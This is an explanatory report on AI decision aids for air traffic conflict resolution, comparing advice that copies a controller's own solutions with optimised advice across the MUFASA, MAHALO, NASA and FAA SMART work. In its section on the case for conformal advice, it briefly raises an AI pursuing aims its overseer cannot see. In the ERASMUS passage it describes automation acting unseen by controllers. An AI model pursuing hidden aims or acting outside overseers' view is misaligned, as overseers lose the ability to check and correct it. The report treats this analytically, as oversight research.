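# Should AI advisors mimic their overseer's reasoning or recommend the best action?

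## Background: advisors, overseers and air traffic conflicts

An AI advisor is a system that proposes an action to a person, who may accept, change or reject it. The overseer is the person who makes that decision and answers for the result. Designers can build an advisor to propose either what this particular overseer would have chosen or whatever scores best on criteria the designers fixed in advance, which may be an action the overseer would never have thought of. The two approaches give the same answer on many problems, but when they differ, somebody has to decide which answer the overseer sees. Much of the direct evidence on that decision comes from air traffic control, where skilled people solve the same kind of problem all day but differ in how they solve it.

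### One conflict, four solutions

Take two airliners at the same altitude. Aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, both at 480 knots, and each has 40 nautical miles to go to the point where their tracks cross at right angles. If nobody intervenes, they reach it together in five minutes. The controller needs to keep them 5 nautical miles apart and has at least four workable ways to do it. In still air, the geometry gives roughly these turns:

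- A behind B: A turns right by 10 degrees.
- B behind A: B turns left by 10 degrees.
- B in front of A: B turns right by 10 degrees.
- A small turn for both: each turns right by 5 degrees, and A again passes behind B.

If the designers of an advisor count the total distance flown, the small turn for both aircraft is best, because the extra distance grows roughly with the square of the angle. Going out and back at 10 degrees adds about 1.3 nautical miles to A's flight, whereas turning both aircraft 5 degrees adds about 0.3 to each. The small turn for both is arguably also the fairest solution, since neither airline bears the whole delay. But the controller then has to instruct two aircraft and put both back on course, so someone who cares most about monitoring effort would rather send A behind B and leave B alone.

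Now let A be a heavy long-haul jet and B a much lighter one. A burns more fuel per extra mile, so designers who take fuel into account would turn B, and sending B behind A resolves the conflict. Sending B in front of A looks like the worst of the four options because the aircraft converge at a shallower angle and stay within 10 nautical miles of each other for about 100 seconds, compared with about 85 if B goes behind. But if B's planned route bends right just after the crossing, turning in front cuts the corner, and B may lose no distance.

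An advisory (a specific proposed solution, such as turning aircraft A 10 degrees right) can be optimal only relative to a list of criteria and a way of weighing them, and the designers chose both. A controller who weighs fuel, fairness and effort differently will sometimes prefer another solution without making a mistake.

### What the controller does and sees

An en route controller manages a block of airspace between airports. The controller watches the traffic on a screen, looks ahead for problems and tells pilots to change heading, speed or altitude. Separation is the minimum distance the controller must keep between aircraft. En route, it is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if the vertical gap is large enough. A conflict exists when two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules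 allow, and the controller still has minutes to act before separation is lost.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined why air traffic controllers so often rejected tools meant to help them. At the time, controllers resolved conflicts largely by hand, with limited decision support. The tools' algorithms typically produced a single, mathematically optimal answer, whereas controllers tend to use rules of thumb and settle for a solution that is good enough. An optimal answer presented without its reasoning can also be hard for a controller to evaluate in the time available.

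Researchers at Delft also developed a display, the solution space diagram, that shows which headings and speeds are safe for a given aircraft, A. Borst, Westin and Hilburn explain its geometry in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*. Another aircraft, B, is at the center of a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles. A's velocity relative to B is its motion as seen from B. If this relative velocity points into the circle, the two aircraft will lose separation. All the relative velocities that do so form a triangle, with its tip at A and its sides touching the circle. Adding B's velocity shifts the triangle so that it shows which of the headings and speeds a controller could assign to A would lead to a loss of separation. The diagram also marks A's minimum and maximum speeds. Any velocity within those limits and outside the triangle keeps the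 two aircraft apart.

In the crossing, A and B start about 56.6 nautical miles apart. The angle between the line joining them and either side of the triangle has a sine of 5/56.6, so it is about 5 degrees. When two aircraft fly at equal speed, a turn by one of them rotates the relative velocity by only half the angle of the turn, so A must turn about 10 degrees to get clear.

The simulator that Borst and his coauthors built used a simplified version. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring of headings appeared around it. Yellow marked headings that would lead to a loss of separation in 5 to 20 minutes, and red marked those that would do so within 5. The controller dragged the aircraft's velocity line to an uncoloured part of the ring and pressed a key to send the instruction. Scrolling the mouse wheel changed the speed in steps of 10 knots and redrew the coloured zones. All traffic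 flew at one altitude, so controllers could not tell aircraft to climb or descend. For A in the example, the coloured band would be about 20 degrees wide and centred on its present heading.

A ring like this lets the controller choose among the four solutions, which is why some researchers would rather show constraints than give advice. In an early trial with three retired controllers and two aerospace students who already knew the concept, the students never lost separation, while the controllers lost it in half of the scenarios. The controllers were sceptical of the display's accuracy and usefulness, and Borst and colleagues speculated that they had relied on their own judgment. Five people are too few to settle anything, and the controllers also had a lower-resolution screen. Still, the trial illustrates the problem the Delft group was concerned with, that experts who have their own working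 method may ignore a usable tool.

### Strategic conformance: product and process

One possible remedy is to make the tool work more like the expert. The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol tried this with its Controller Resolution Assistant, which drew on a library of controllers' strategies and offered a ranked list of about four solutions chosen to suit most controllers. According to Westin, controllers in small-scale tests received it well overall, but they hesitated over its proposals and spent a good deal of time searching the list for one they preferred. An aid designed for the average controller may not suit any individual very well, because preferences vary, including from place to place. Controllers in Lisbon favoured lateral solutions, such as turns, while those in Malmö favoured changes of altitude.

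In a chapter based on a paper with Borst and Hilburn, Westin defines strategic conformance as how closely an automated aid's problem-solving style matches that of the particular person who works with it. A conformal advisory matches the overseer's own way of solving the problem. In practice, the researchers matched the choice of aircraft, the type of manoeuvre (heading, speed or both) and its direction. A nonconformal advisory departs from the overseer's way, whether or not it is optimal. If a controller would send aircraft A behind aircraft B, advice to send B behind A is nonconformal, whether it came from a fuel-saving algorithm, a colleague with other habits or a software fault.

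On this definition, a problem-solving style consists of a product, which is the solution, and a process, which is the strategy that led to it. In Westin's example, which fits the crossing well, the product is to turn A behind B, and the process is the reasoning that A should go behind because it is the slower aircraft. A product match means that the advisor and overseer reach the same answer, and a process match means that they use the same reasoning.

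An advisor can recommend the same action as the controller without sharing the controller's reasoning, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a controller might always send the slower aircraft behind, while the advisor minimises fuel. If A is slower and also needs less fuel to turn, they will agree on sending A behind B, but they will disagree the first time turning the slower aircraft uses more fuel. Conversely, an advisor might follow the controller's rule but use newer speed data, which shows that B is now slower. It will then propose sending B behind A, and the controller will see a disagreement even though only the input differs.

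The overseer cannot directly observe which of these cases applies. The screen shows an instruction to turn an aircraft, which many different calculations could have produced. Westin therefore calls the process "apparent", because the controller infers it from the advisor's observable behaviour. A long run of advisories narrows the possibilities only if it includes cases where the candidate strategies give different answers. If the slower aircraft is also the cheaper one to turn in a hundred conflicts, the controller cannot tell from them whether the advisor chooses by speed or by cost. An explanation attached to the advisory would help only to the extent that it described the calculation correctly. The controller experiments were an extreme case of this gap between product and process, because their conformal advisories were disguised recordings of each controller's earlier solutions, not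 the output of a conflict-solving algorithm.

### Two reasons for wanting a match

An overseer may be more willing to use advice that resembles their own thinking, and may also be better able to check it. These benefits are separate, although designers often mention them together. Kirwan and Flynn, who assessed the idea behind the Controller Resolution Assistant, included both in a list of arguments that Westin reproduces. They argued that an aid that behaves like a good controller will seem intuitive and so foster trust and acceptance. They also argued that controllers will quickly understand why the aid proposed a solution and will find it easier to tell when something is wrong, for instance after a system failure.

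These claims need different evidence. Acceptance, the overseer's decision to carry out an advisory, is easy to count, and a higher rate for conformal advice would support the claim about use. It would not support the claim about checking, because a controller who accepted everything without looking would have a 100% acceptance rate. Testing whether people check familiar advice better requires including bad advisories and recording who catches them. In the simulations, Westin deliberately used only advisories that were safe and solved the conflict, so that doubts about reliability would not affect the results. The thesis also set aside the problem of people relying too much on automation.

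In a single decision, a controller's willingness to use advice may also not match their ability to check it. A controller who dislikes crossing in front might refuse to send B in front of A even if the solution space diagram shows at a glance that it is safe. The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the advisor proposes sending A behind B, the controller had the same idea, and both have overlooked a third aircraft that A will now approach. The match makes the controller more likely to accept the advice and gives them no new reason to look again. One of Kirwan and Flynn's arguments against such aids was that the automation will make the same mistakes as the controller.

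Their two points about error are compatible because they concern different errors. A controller who shares an advisor's usual rule of sending the slower aircraft behind has a good chance of noticing if a data fault makes the advisor do the reverse, but very little chance of noticing if the rule itself is wrong for the situation. Westin also warns that conformal systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. This makes a match attractive to anyone who wants people to adopt a tool, and is a reason for caution about treating adoption as a sign that the tool is good.

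### AI advice in air traffic control in 2026

The most prominent recent system predicts congestion and capacity problems, which is a different task from handling the crossing of A and B. On September 21, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of this system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), around Washington, D.C. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on roughly 200 sources of data, from the weather and the paths of flights to staffing levels among controllers, so that staff can consider scheduling and routing changes hours or days ahead.

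SMART advises on routes and departure times. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a planning layer that helps the agency, airlines and other operators agree on the most efficient options before flights depart. The "conflicts" it mentions predicting are conflicts in a wider sense. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* refers to schedule and routing conflicts, such as too many flights planned through the same airspace. SMART does not control aircraft or tell a controller to turn A behind B.

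SMART's output passes through several people before it can change a flight. Ryan (2026) describes the process in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to individual air traffic facilities, where local management decides whether to implement them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The overseer of SMART's advice, meaning the person who makes the final decision, is therefore a facility manager, who receives a recommendation after other people have handled it.

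As the FAA describes it, SMART is an advisor that recommends the best action, judged mainly by efficiency. The agency said SMART contributed to 180 reroutings in its first weeks, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures cover only changes that people adopted, so they don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or whether anyone caught a bad one.

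On November 10 the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centers. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, staff training and oversight. The announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, House Democrats were still seeking details on all three subjects, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

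## Do controllers reject advice unlike their own? The experiments

Earlier aids that imitated controllers never matched any one controller exactly, so a rejection could always mean that the imitation was poor. The MUFASA project, part of SESAR, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, avoided this problem by replaying each controller's own recorded solutions as advice from a machine. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) published the experiment under the title *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*

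### MUFASA: controllers meet their own solutions

Sixteen professional controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Most were fairly new to the job, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, and three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training. In the first week, each worked through 16 two-minute traffic scenarios without advice. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, hidden among other traffic. The researchers had created the 16 scenarios from four originals by rotating each one to make four versions and renaming the entry and exit points, so each controller met each conflict four times without knowing it.

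After a two-week break, the same controllers worked through the scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. It drew a proposed solution on the solution space diagram, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Accepting it carried out the instruction at once, while rejecting it left the controller to find another solution. Half of the advisories were replays of the controller's own solutions. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by slowing aircraft A where this controller had turned aircraft B. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised the replays.

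Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also answered faster when the solution was their own (4.9 seconds on average, versus 5.9) and reported agreeing with it more. If matching a controller's own solution made no difference, a gap in acceptance this wide would appear in about one in 200 such experiments.

Heavier traffic raised acceptance about as much as copying the controller's own solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the denser scenarios, with 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, compared with 57.0% in the lighter ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may have stopped evaluating the advice early. Acceptance may therefore be a poor measure of whether controllers approved of the advice.

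The researchers also varied the aid's authority, because *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) had noted that people in other fields accept decision-making automation less as its authority grows. In some runs an advisory lapsed if the controller did nothing, and in others it went ahead. This made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the 15 seconds run out.

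The researchers were struck that controllers sometimes rejected replays of their own work. The thesis counts 64 rejections among 256 replays, or 25%, while TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page for the follow-up, gives 61, or 23.8%. A larger discrepancy is that the thesis reports 512 advisories in total, although 16 controllers with 16 assisted scenarios each would have received 256. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the result.

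Controllers rejected 43.4% of their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected 25% of their own, so the mismatch explains only about 18 points of the 43.4%. Most of the rejections might have happened whoever the solution came from. The true effect of a mismatch could be larger, though, if some of the replays were poor matches. Westin suspects that they were, because controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution (7.2 seconds) than their own (6.0 seconds), when a plainly foreign solution should be quick to reject. A replay reproduces what a controller did on one occasion rather than how they usually work, so some replays may have been one-off choices that the controller had since come to regard as bad.

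MUFASA did not test whether controllers reject *better* advice. The nonconformal advisories were colleagues' ordinary solutions, which nobody had selected for being shorter, cheaper or safer than the controller's own. A controller who refused one and used a familiar method instead did not necessarily give up a better solution. The 43.4% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much good advice controllers would reject from an optimising system.

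Some of the nonconformal advice may also have been worse than the conformal advice. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of every planned conflict favoured certain solutions, for instance because they needed a smaller detour. In a later analysis in the thesis, most controllers facing conflicts of this kind arrived at the same final arrangement of the two aircraft. If most controllers choose the favoured solution, a solution that contrasts with theirs will tend to come from the minority who didn't. Part of the gap in acceptance may then be due to controllers refusing clumsier solutions that any competent colleague would also have refused. The experiment can't separate this from a preference for their own solutions.

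### The 2015 follow-up

Controllers may have rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time because they disliked advice from machines, didn't understand what the aid was proposing, or solved the same problem differently on different days. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations in 2015, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, with five experienced controllers and nine trainees in Sweden. The planned conflict resembled the crossing of A and B described earlier, but both aircraft flew at 260 knots.

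In the source study, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories, and in the other that automation had generated them. The solutions were the same in both sessions. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, and the one they rejected was a conformal advisory with the automation label. Acceptance was so nearly complete that neither the label nor the match could have much effect on it. Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one participant said there had been "no reason to distrust them".

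In questionnaires, however, participants tended to say that the human source's solutions were more like their own and its advice somewhat safer. Two of the five were neutral on every question, so this tendency came from three people. Still, it suggests that a label can change how similar an advisor seems without changing what people do with its advice.

It is hard to say why these controllers accepted almost everything. Heavy traffic alone doesn't explain it, because the trainees accepted only 72.2% in the same crowded scenario. The researchers describe an "accept all" strategy among the experienced group, but this describes the behaviour without explaining it.

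The display study tested trainees with two versions of the solution space diagram. The simpler one was the ring, and the fuller one showed the triangles themselves, covering every speed the aircraft could fly. The researchers expected a match to matter less with the fuller display, because a trainee could see why an unfamiliar solution worked. Trainees accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 nonconformal ones (66.7%). The gap was in the same direction as in the MUFASA result but smaller, and it was nowhere near statistical significance. Two decisions the other way would have removed it. Acceptance was 72.2% with either display.

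The trainees nevertheless preferred the triangles and said these made it easier to understand why the system had suggested a solution, although they also found them more cluttered. They tended to use speed changes more with the triangles, a trend that came mainly from three people. This caused a problem the researchers had not planned for, because they had recorded each trainee's own solutions with the ring, and those solutions might no longer suit the trainee when using the triangles. Agreement was highest for nonconformal advice shown with the triangles, so advice that matches a person's style on one display may not suit them after the display is redesigned.

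For the consistency study, the researchers used the solutions that all 14 people had produced before they received any advice. Each person had met the crossing four times, again in disguise. If three matching solutions out of four count as consistent, seven people consistently sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one, and four consistently sent it in front. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Westin later combined these data with the MUFASA recordings and found a similar pattern. Controllers were consistent about broad strategy, such as going behind or in front, but not about the direction of a turn or the exact number of degrees.

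The evidence for even the broad habits is weaker than it sounds. If participants had tossed a coin each time to decide between going behind and going in front, each would have had a 62.5% chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four. About nine of the 14 would then have looked consistent, which is not far short of the actual 11. Westin and his coauthors also classified solutions in four different ways, and every participant was consistent on at least one of them. They concede that the relevance of their patterns is open to question.

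The participants' stated preferences didn't match their behavior. Seven of them regularly solved the conflict so that A passed behind B. When the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve it, nobody chose that arrangement, and four people chose the reverse. A personal advisor built from interviews would therefore have differed from one built from recordings. The follow-up made inconsistency a plausible explanation for the self-rejections in MUFASA, but it didn't show that inconsistency had caused them.

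### MAHALO: personal, group and optimal advice

A later European project, MAHALO, made the comparison missing from MUFASA by including an advisor that optimised and ignored controllers' preferences. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. (A later paper by the project team gives the number as 35 in one place and 36 in another.) They discarded faulty data from two people and analysed data from 18 Italian and 14 Swedish controllers, who averaged 21 and 16.5 years of experience respectively, much more than the Shannon group.

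Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, consisting of six scenarios repeated six times. Four to six weeks later they returned to supervise an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a change of heading whenever it detected a conflict. The advisories came in three kinds:

- A personal advisory followed the controller's own earlier solutions to that conflict.
- A group advisory came from a neural network that the team had trained on the participants' pooled solutions.
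- An optimal advisory came from an algorithm that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. It chose how far ahead to act and how much separation to aim for.

The team also varied how much of the reason for an advisory controllers could see. The lowest level showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included the separation distance the advisory was aiming for. Controllers could carry out an advisory as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. Every controller saw two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of advisory and explanation level.

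The results differed from one conflict to the next.

| Site and angle of conflict | Separation the optimal advisory aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Usual response to the optimal advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimal, ahead of personal and group | Accepted as given |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference | No clear difference from the others |
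| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimal, ahead of group | Often nudged |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimal | Often nudged or turned the other way |

In the first Italian conflict, optimal advice did better than advice modelled on the controller's own approach. But when the team asked the Italian controllers how closely each advisory resembled what they would have done themselves, they rated the optimal advisory as *more* similar than the personal one, so the personal model had failed to reproduce their approach as intended. The result fits the idea that controllers favour familiar advice at least as well as it fits the idea that they favour good advice.

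The personal models were weak because the researchers had so little data to build them from. They had meant to train a neural network for each controller, but 36 solutions per person were too few for it to learn reliably. Instead, they built each model from whatever patterns they could find in six solutions to the same conflict. A few controllers were very consistent, for example always turning the same aircraft right and behind the other. Most varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left. Predicting a controller's decision, as MAHALO and any working system would have to do, turned out to be much harder than replaying an actual one, as MUFASA could.

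"Optimal" also meant different things at the two sites, because the researchers gave the algorithm different options. In Italy it proposed small turns of about 15 degrees, early in the scenario, with a fairly tight margin. In Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than twice the required separation. The Swedish controllers who altered its advice in the 134-degree conflict mostly brought the aircraft closer together. Some of them may have made the optimal advice more efficient by shortening the detour, but the paper doesn't report the extra distance flown.

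Controllers generally responded better to the optimal advisory when the separation distance it aimed for was closer to the one they usually left. In the unaided session they had tended to fall into two clusters by average separation distance, so the team split each site in half according to how close a controller's usual margin was to the advisory's. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the full explanation on screen, the typical controller in the closer half left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts gave 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and ten of the eleven favoured the closer half. The pattern is probably real, but the groups had only seven or nine people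 each, and the researchers drew the dividing line after seeing how the margins fell.

The exception helps explain what happened when controllers received more information. In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, when controllers saw only a heading line, those whose margins were *farther* from the optimal one agreed more with the optimal advice. With the full explanation, they agreed less than the others, although this second difference was not significant. A heading line doesn't show how far apart the aircraft will pass. The full explanation gave that distance, so controllers could compare it with the one they preferred, and those who preferred a different distance had a reason to object.

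More explanation had no significant overall effect, and the trends that did appear were towards less agreement. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, agreement with both personal and optimal advice fell as the explanation grew, while agreement with group advice rose. The researchers had expected explanation to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They came to think that its purpose is to help an overseer judge whether a solution suits the situation, which will sometimes mean agreeing with it less. That seems right, and it means that a fall in acceptance after adding an explanation doesn't by itself show that the explanation was bad.

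The project team's summary is more favourable to personalisation than these results warrant. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system, and that the greatest benefits came from highly personalised advice with little explanation. They also state that advice modelled on the group's preferences brings no added benefit. Yet personal advice did worse than optimal advice in one of the four conflicts, and group advice did better than optimal advice in another. The experiment better supports the team's narrower point that a controller's response to an advisory depends partly on how close the advisory comes to the separation the controller prefers.

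### NASA: tools that controllers could overrule

In the European experiments, controllers received advice whether or not they wanted it. In a simulation run by NASA's Ames Research Center in August 2012, controllers could ask for it. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*, by Homola, Morey and colleagues, examines one part of that simulation, with traffic about 50% heavier than normal in airspace modelled on Cleveland's. Five controllers, each responsible for a different sector, could ask a tool to compute a solution to a conflict. They could tell it which aircraft they would rather move, then accept, modify or reject its solution.

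The controllers accepted 46% of the 258 usable solutions the tool displayed and rejected 54%, a higher rejection rate than the Shannon controllers had shown for their colleagues' solutions. Yet they seemed to trust the tool. They rated their confidence in its solutions at an average of 5.5 out of 7, and all five ranked it first or second among the tools they had. Their requests also held steady over the six runs, with about 43 solutions displayed in each.

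Many of the rejections had practical causes, since even a sound solution could cause more work than the alternative. About half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, while controllers had to radio the others and then enter the change by hand. Controllers rejected 47% of solutions for the data-link aircraft and 74% for the rest. They also rejected 75% of solutions that would have moved an aircraft under another controller, which would have required coordination, compared with 51% for their own aircraft.

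After rejecting a solution, controllers most often tried one for the other aircraft in the pair. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", asking for a solution to see how it would interact with the surrounding traffic before they settled on a plan. The counting method also raised the number of rejections, because a controller who saw a proposed right turn and then ordered a left turn was counted as rejecting the advice. The Swedish controllers, by contrast, accepted advisories they disagreed with, so neither acceptance nor rejection is a reliable sign of whether a controller trusts the advice.

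In another part of the same simulation, traffic was twice the normal capacity and the automation resolved most conflicts on its own. It referred a conflict to the controller only if the solution would exceed set limits, such as a delay of 90 seconds or a turn of 60 degrees. Controllers could type a command to stop it from sending instructions to a particular aircraft. Hunt, Homola and colleagues examined when the five controllers used this command in *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*.

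Two of the five controllers accounted for 40 of the 51 conflicts in which somebody blocked the automation. The experimenters had prompted seven of the 51. In nearly half of those 40 conflicts, the controller blocked the automation and then waited, having judged that the alert was false and the aircraft would pass safely. Often one of the aircraft was climbing or descending, and the controller expected it to clear the other's altitude in time. In most of the others, the controller changed an aircraft's altitude, apparently to avoid the turns that the automation would have ordered in crowded airspace. Boredom also contributed. One controller said "Oh, got something to do!" when a new conflict appeared, and blocked the automation from handling it.

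A controller may reject advice because they prefer altitude changes to turns, which is the kind of difference in style the Delft researchers had in mind. A controller may also reject advice because they have correctly spotted a false alert, which is an error in the automation. A count of rejections does not distinguish between the two. An advisor that learned to avoid both by predicting when a particular controller would object would be more acceptable, but the better response to a false alert is to fix the system that detects conflicts, regardless of who is on duty.

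### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported conclusion is only that controllers lean towards their own solutions when they can choose freely among safe ones. MUFASA provides the strongest evidence, but it tested only 16 people from one control centre. Their hundreds of decisions are not independent observations, because each person's habits affect all of his or her answers. MAHALO had twice as many people but only two conflicts, and its results varied by conflict and site. NASA's findings come from five controllers who behaved so differently from one another that Hunt and colleagues treated them as case studies.

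The simulators also removed some of the choices that distinguish one controller from another. In MUFASA and the 2015 follow-up, participants could not change an aircraft's altitude, which the controllers in Malmö preferred to do. If a Swedish participant shared that preference, even the conformal advisory may have copied only their second choice.

These experiments lasted for a session or two. Each Shannon controller had about half an hour of assisted traffic, or about an hour if the larger count of advisories is right, which is enough to measure a first reaction to a new aid. Westin thinks a match may be most useful when a system is first introduced, which would fit a preference that fades as people gain experience with unfamiliar advice. The preference could just as well grow stronger after a few bad experiences. Finding out would take weeks or months with the same controllers.

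The most serious gap is in the evidence on outcomes. MUFASA and its follow-up offered only safe advisories, so controllers could accept carelessly or refuse on a whim without consequence. The source and display studies recorded no losses of separation in any condition, which is reassuring about the participants but doesn't show which kind of advice is safer. MAHALO measured how far controllers changed the advised separation, but not the effect of those changes on delay or fuel use. To choose between an advisor that copies the overseer and one that recommends the best action, researchers would need to offer some advice that clearly beats the controller's own solution and some that is wrong, then score the resulting traffic.

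## The case for advising as the overseer would decide

Defenders of an AI advisor that proposes what its overseer would have chosen anyway make two separate arguments. The first is practical. Advice does no good if people reject it, and people seem to accept familiar advice more readily. The second concerns safety. An AI has less room to pursue aims its overseer cannot see if it can take only actions the overseer understands and approves in advance. The practical argument favours copying the overseer's habits, while the safety argument supports only the weaker requirement of understanding and approval.

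### Advice has to be used

The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), an American aid that warned air traffic controllers of coming conflicts, came from technology-centred design. Westin cites a study by Bolic, who concluded that controllers rejected URET in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts. They found it slow because they had often noticed a conflict before it warned them. They used it instead to amend routes and to replace the flight strips on which they tracked each flight. Copying the controllers' preferred solutions would not have made its warnings any earlier. URET is therefore better evidence that a tool must fit the overseer's work than that it must reproduce the overseer's answers.

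Eurocontrol's Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) was based on how controllers resolve conflicts. *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024) reports that CORA's researchers showed 12 still images of conflicts to controllers from seven countries to find out what rules the controllers used. Kirwan and Flynn argued that solutions built this way were known to work and had been proven over time. But the designers considered it reasonable to aim for solutions that suited 80% of controllers, which could leave the other 20% with advice that didn't match their own style.

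Another European project, ERASMUS, avoided the problem of acceptance by not asking the controller. As Westin and colleagues describe it, the automation adjusted aircraft speeds by up to 10%, which its designers expected controllers to barely notice, and reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80%. The controllers were not bothered, and half of them questioned whether they needed access to the system's logic. This approach prevents people from rejecting advice by never showing it to them, but that also prevents them from overseeing it. The argument about use applies only where a person still has to decide.

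In those cases, familiar advice should take less time to judge, and the Shannon controllers did respond about a second faster to their own solutions. In driving experiments that Westin summarises, Goodrich and Boer tuned a cruise control system to the way drivers brake, regulate their speed and keep their distance from the car ahead. Drivers trusted the tuned system more and became better at detecting its limits and returning to manual control. Keeping a distance is a much simpler skill than resolving conflicts, but the result suggests that matching a system to its users can help them supervise it as well as accept it.

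Optimised advice may also be awkward to carry out. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, complain that optimisers often produce manoeuvres that meet the mathematical requirements but look "erratic or robotic" to controllers. Controllers expect tidy headings and standard traffic flows, and designers struggle to express these preferences as numbers. The preferences are partly a matter of taste, but controllers also have to convey each manoeuvre to a pilot in standard phrases. Some systems trained by trial and error keep making tiny changes to heading or speed, and pilots would have to follow every one. Kent and colleagues build these systems, but they offer no experiment to support their complaint.

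Their alternative, Agent Mallard, chooses from a ranked list of strategies based on expert controllers' reasoning. It might move two conflicting aircraft onto parallel lanes or have one climb while the other descends. Before issuing an instruction, Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic in the sector, allowing for wind, slow pilots and 15 minutes of lost radio contact. If the simulation reveals a new conflict, Mallard tries another strategy. Early walkthroughs with UK controllers and tests on simplified traffic suggest that its behaviour agrees with expert reasoning. However, Mallard draws on the profession's general habits and isn't tailored to the individual controller.

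In conflicts like the crossing of aircraft A and B, the "best" solution depends on which criteria the designers choose. Westin argues that where no objective standard exists, the human is the best judge of a decision's quality, and matching the human's answer is most valuable. Where a standard does exist, Westin would rather match the human's process, so that the advisor weighs the same criteria as the overseer but more accurately and consistently.

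That seems a sensible division, but the lack of an agreed standard does not make every expert right. Controllers disagree about the same conflict, so deferring to "the expert" means deferring to whoever is on duty. Some parts of the problem also have clear standards. If two solutions are equally safe, easy to monitor and fair to both airlines, a controller's preference for the one that burns more fuel is hard to defend.

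### Learning a controller's habits

To match an individual, an advisor first has to learn what that individual does. Asking is unreliable. Kirwan and Flynn warned that experts cannot readily explain their expertise, and in the 2015 follow-up to MUFASA, participants' stated preferences contradicted their recorded solutions. Behaviour cloning instead uses a program that records the situations an expert faced and what the expert did in each, then learns to predict the action from the situation.

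Guleria applied this method to eight experienced controllers, who resolved conflicts on a realistic radar display of a sector in Singapore's airspace. Five models make predictions in sequence, and each receives the answers of the models before it:

1. Which aircraft should move?
2. How long before the loss of separation should it start?
3. What heading should it take?
4. How far should it stray from its route?
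5. At which waypoint should it rejoin the route?

Each model combines the predictions of 500 decision trees. Two controllers, A and B, had distinctive styles and provided enough data for personal models. Guleria pooled the data from the other six, whose solutions were similar. The models performed as follows on conflicts held back from training.

| | Controller A | Controller B | Six others, pooled |
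|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded solutions | 612 | 571 | 398 |
| Correct aircraft | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Average error in heading | 5.5 degrees | 5.2 degrees | 5.3 degrees |
| Average error in distance off route | 1.2 nautical miles | 1.6 nautical miles | 1.8 nautical miles |
| Correct waypoint | 93.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

The two personal models had far more data than MAHALO's 36 solutions per controller, which probably explains much of the improvement. But an error of 5 degrees is still about a third of a typical turn, which was 11 to 18 degrees for the six pooled controllers. Copying safe controllers also didn't guarantee safe advice, so Guleria had to add a rule that moved the aircraft farther off its route, half a nautical mile at a time, until the predicted path kept it safely separated.

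A personal advisor would also have to handle conflicts its overseer had never shown it how to resolve. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) reports that a program could learn an operator's strategy and apply it to similar but new conflicts. Guleria objects that the work covered only three crossing angles and let the operator move only one predetermined aircraft. The paper also does not establish whether operators would accept the resulting advice more readily.

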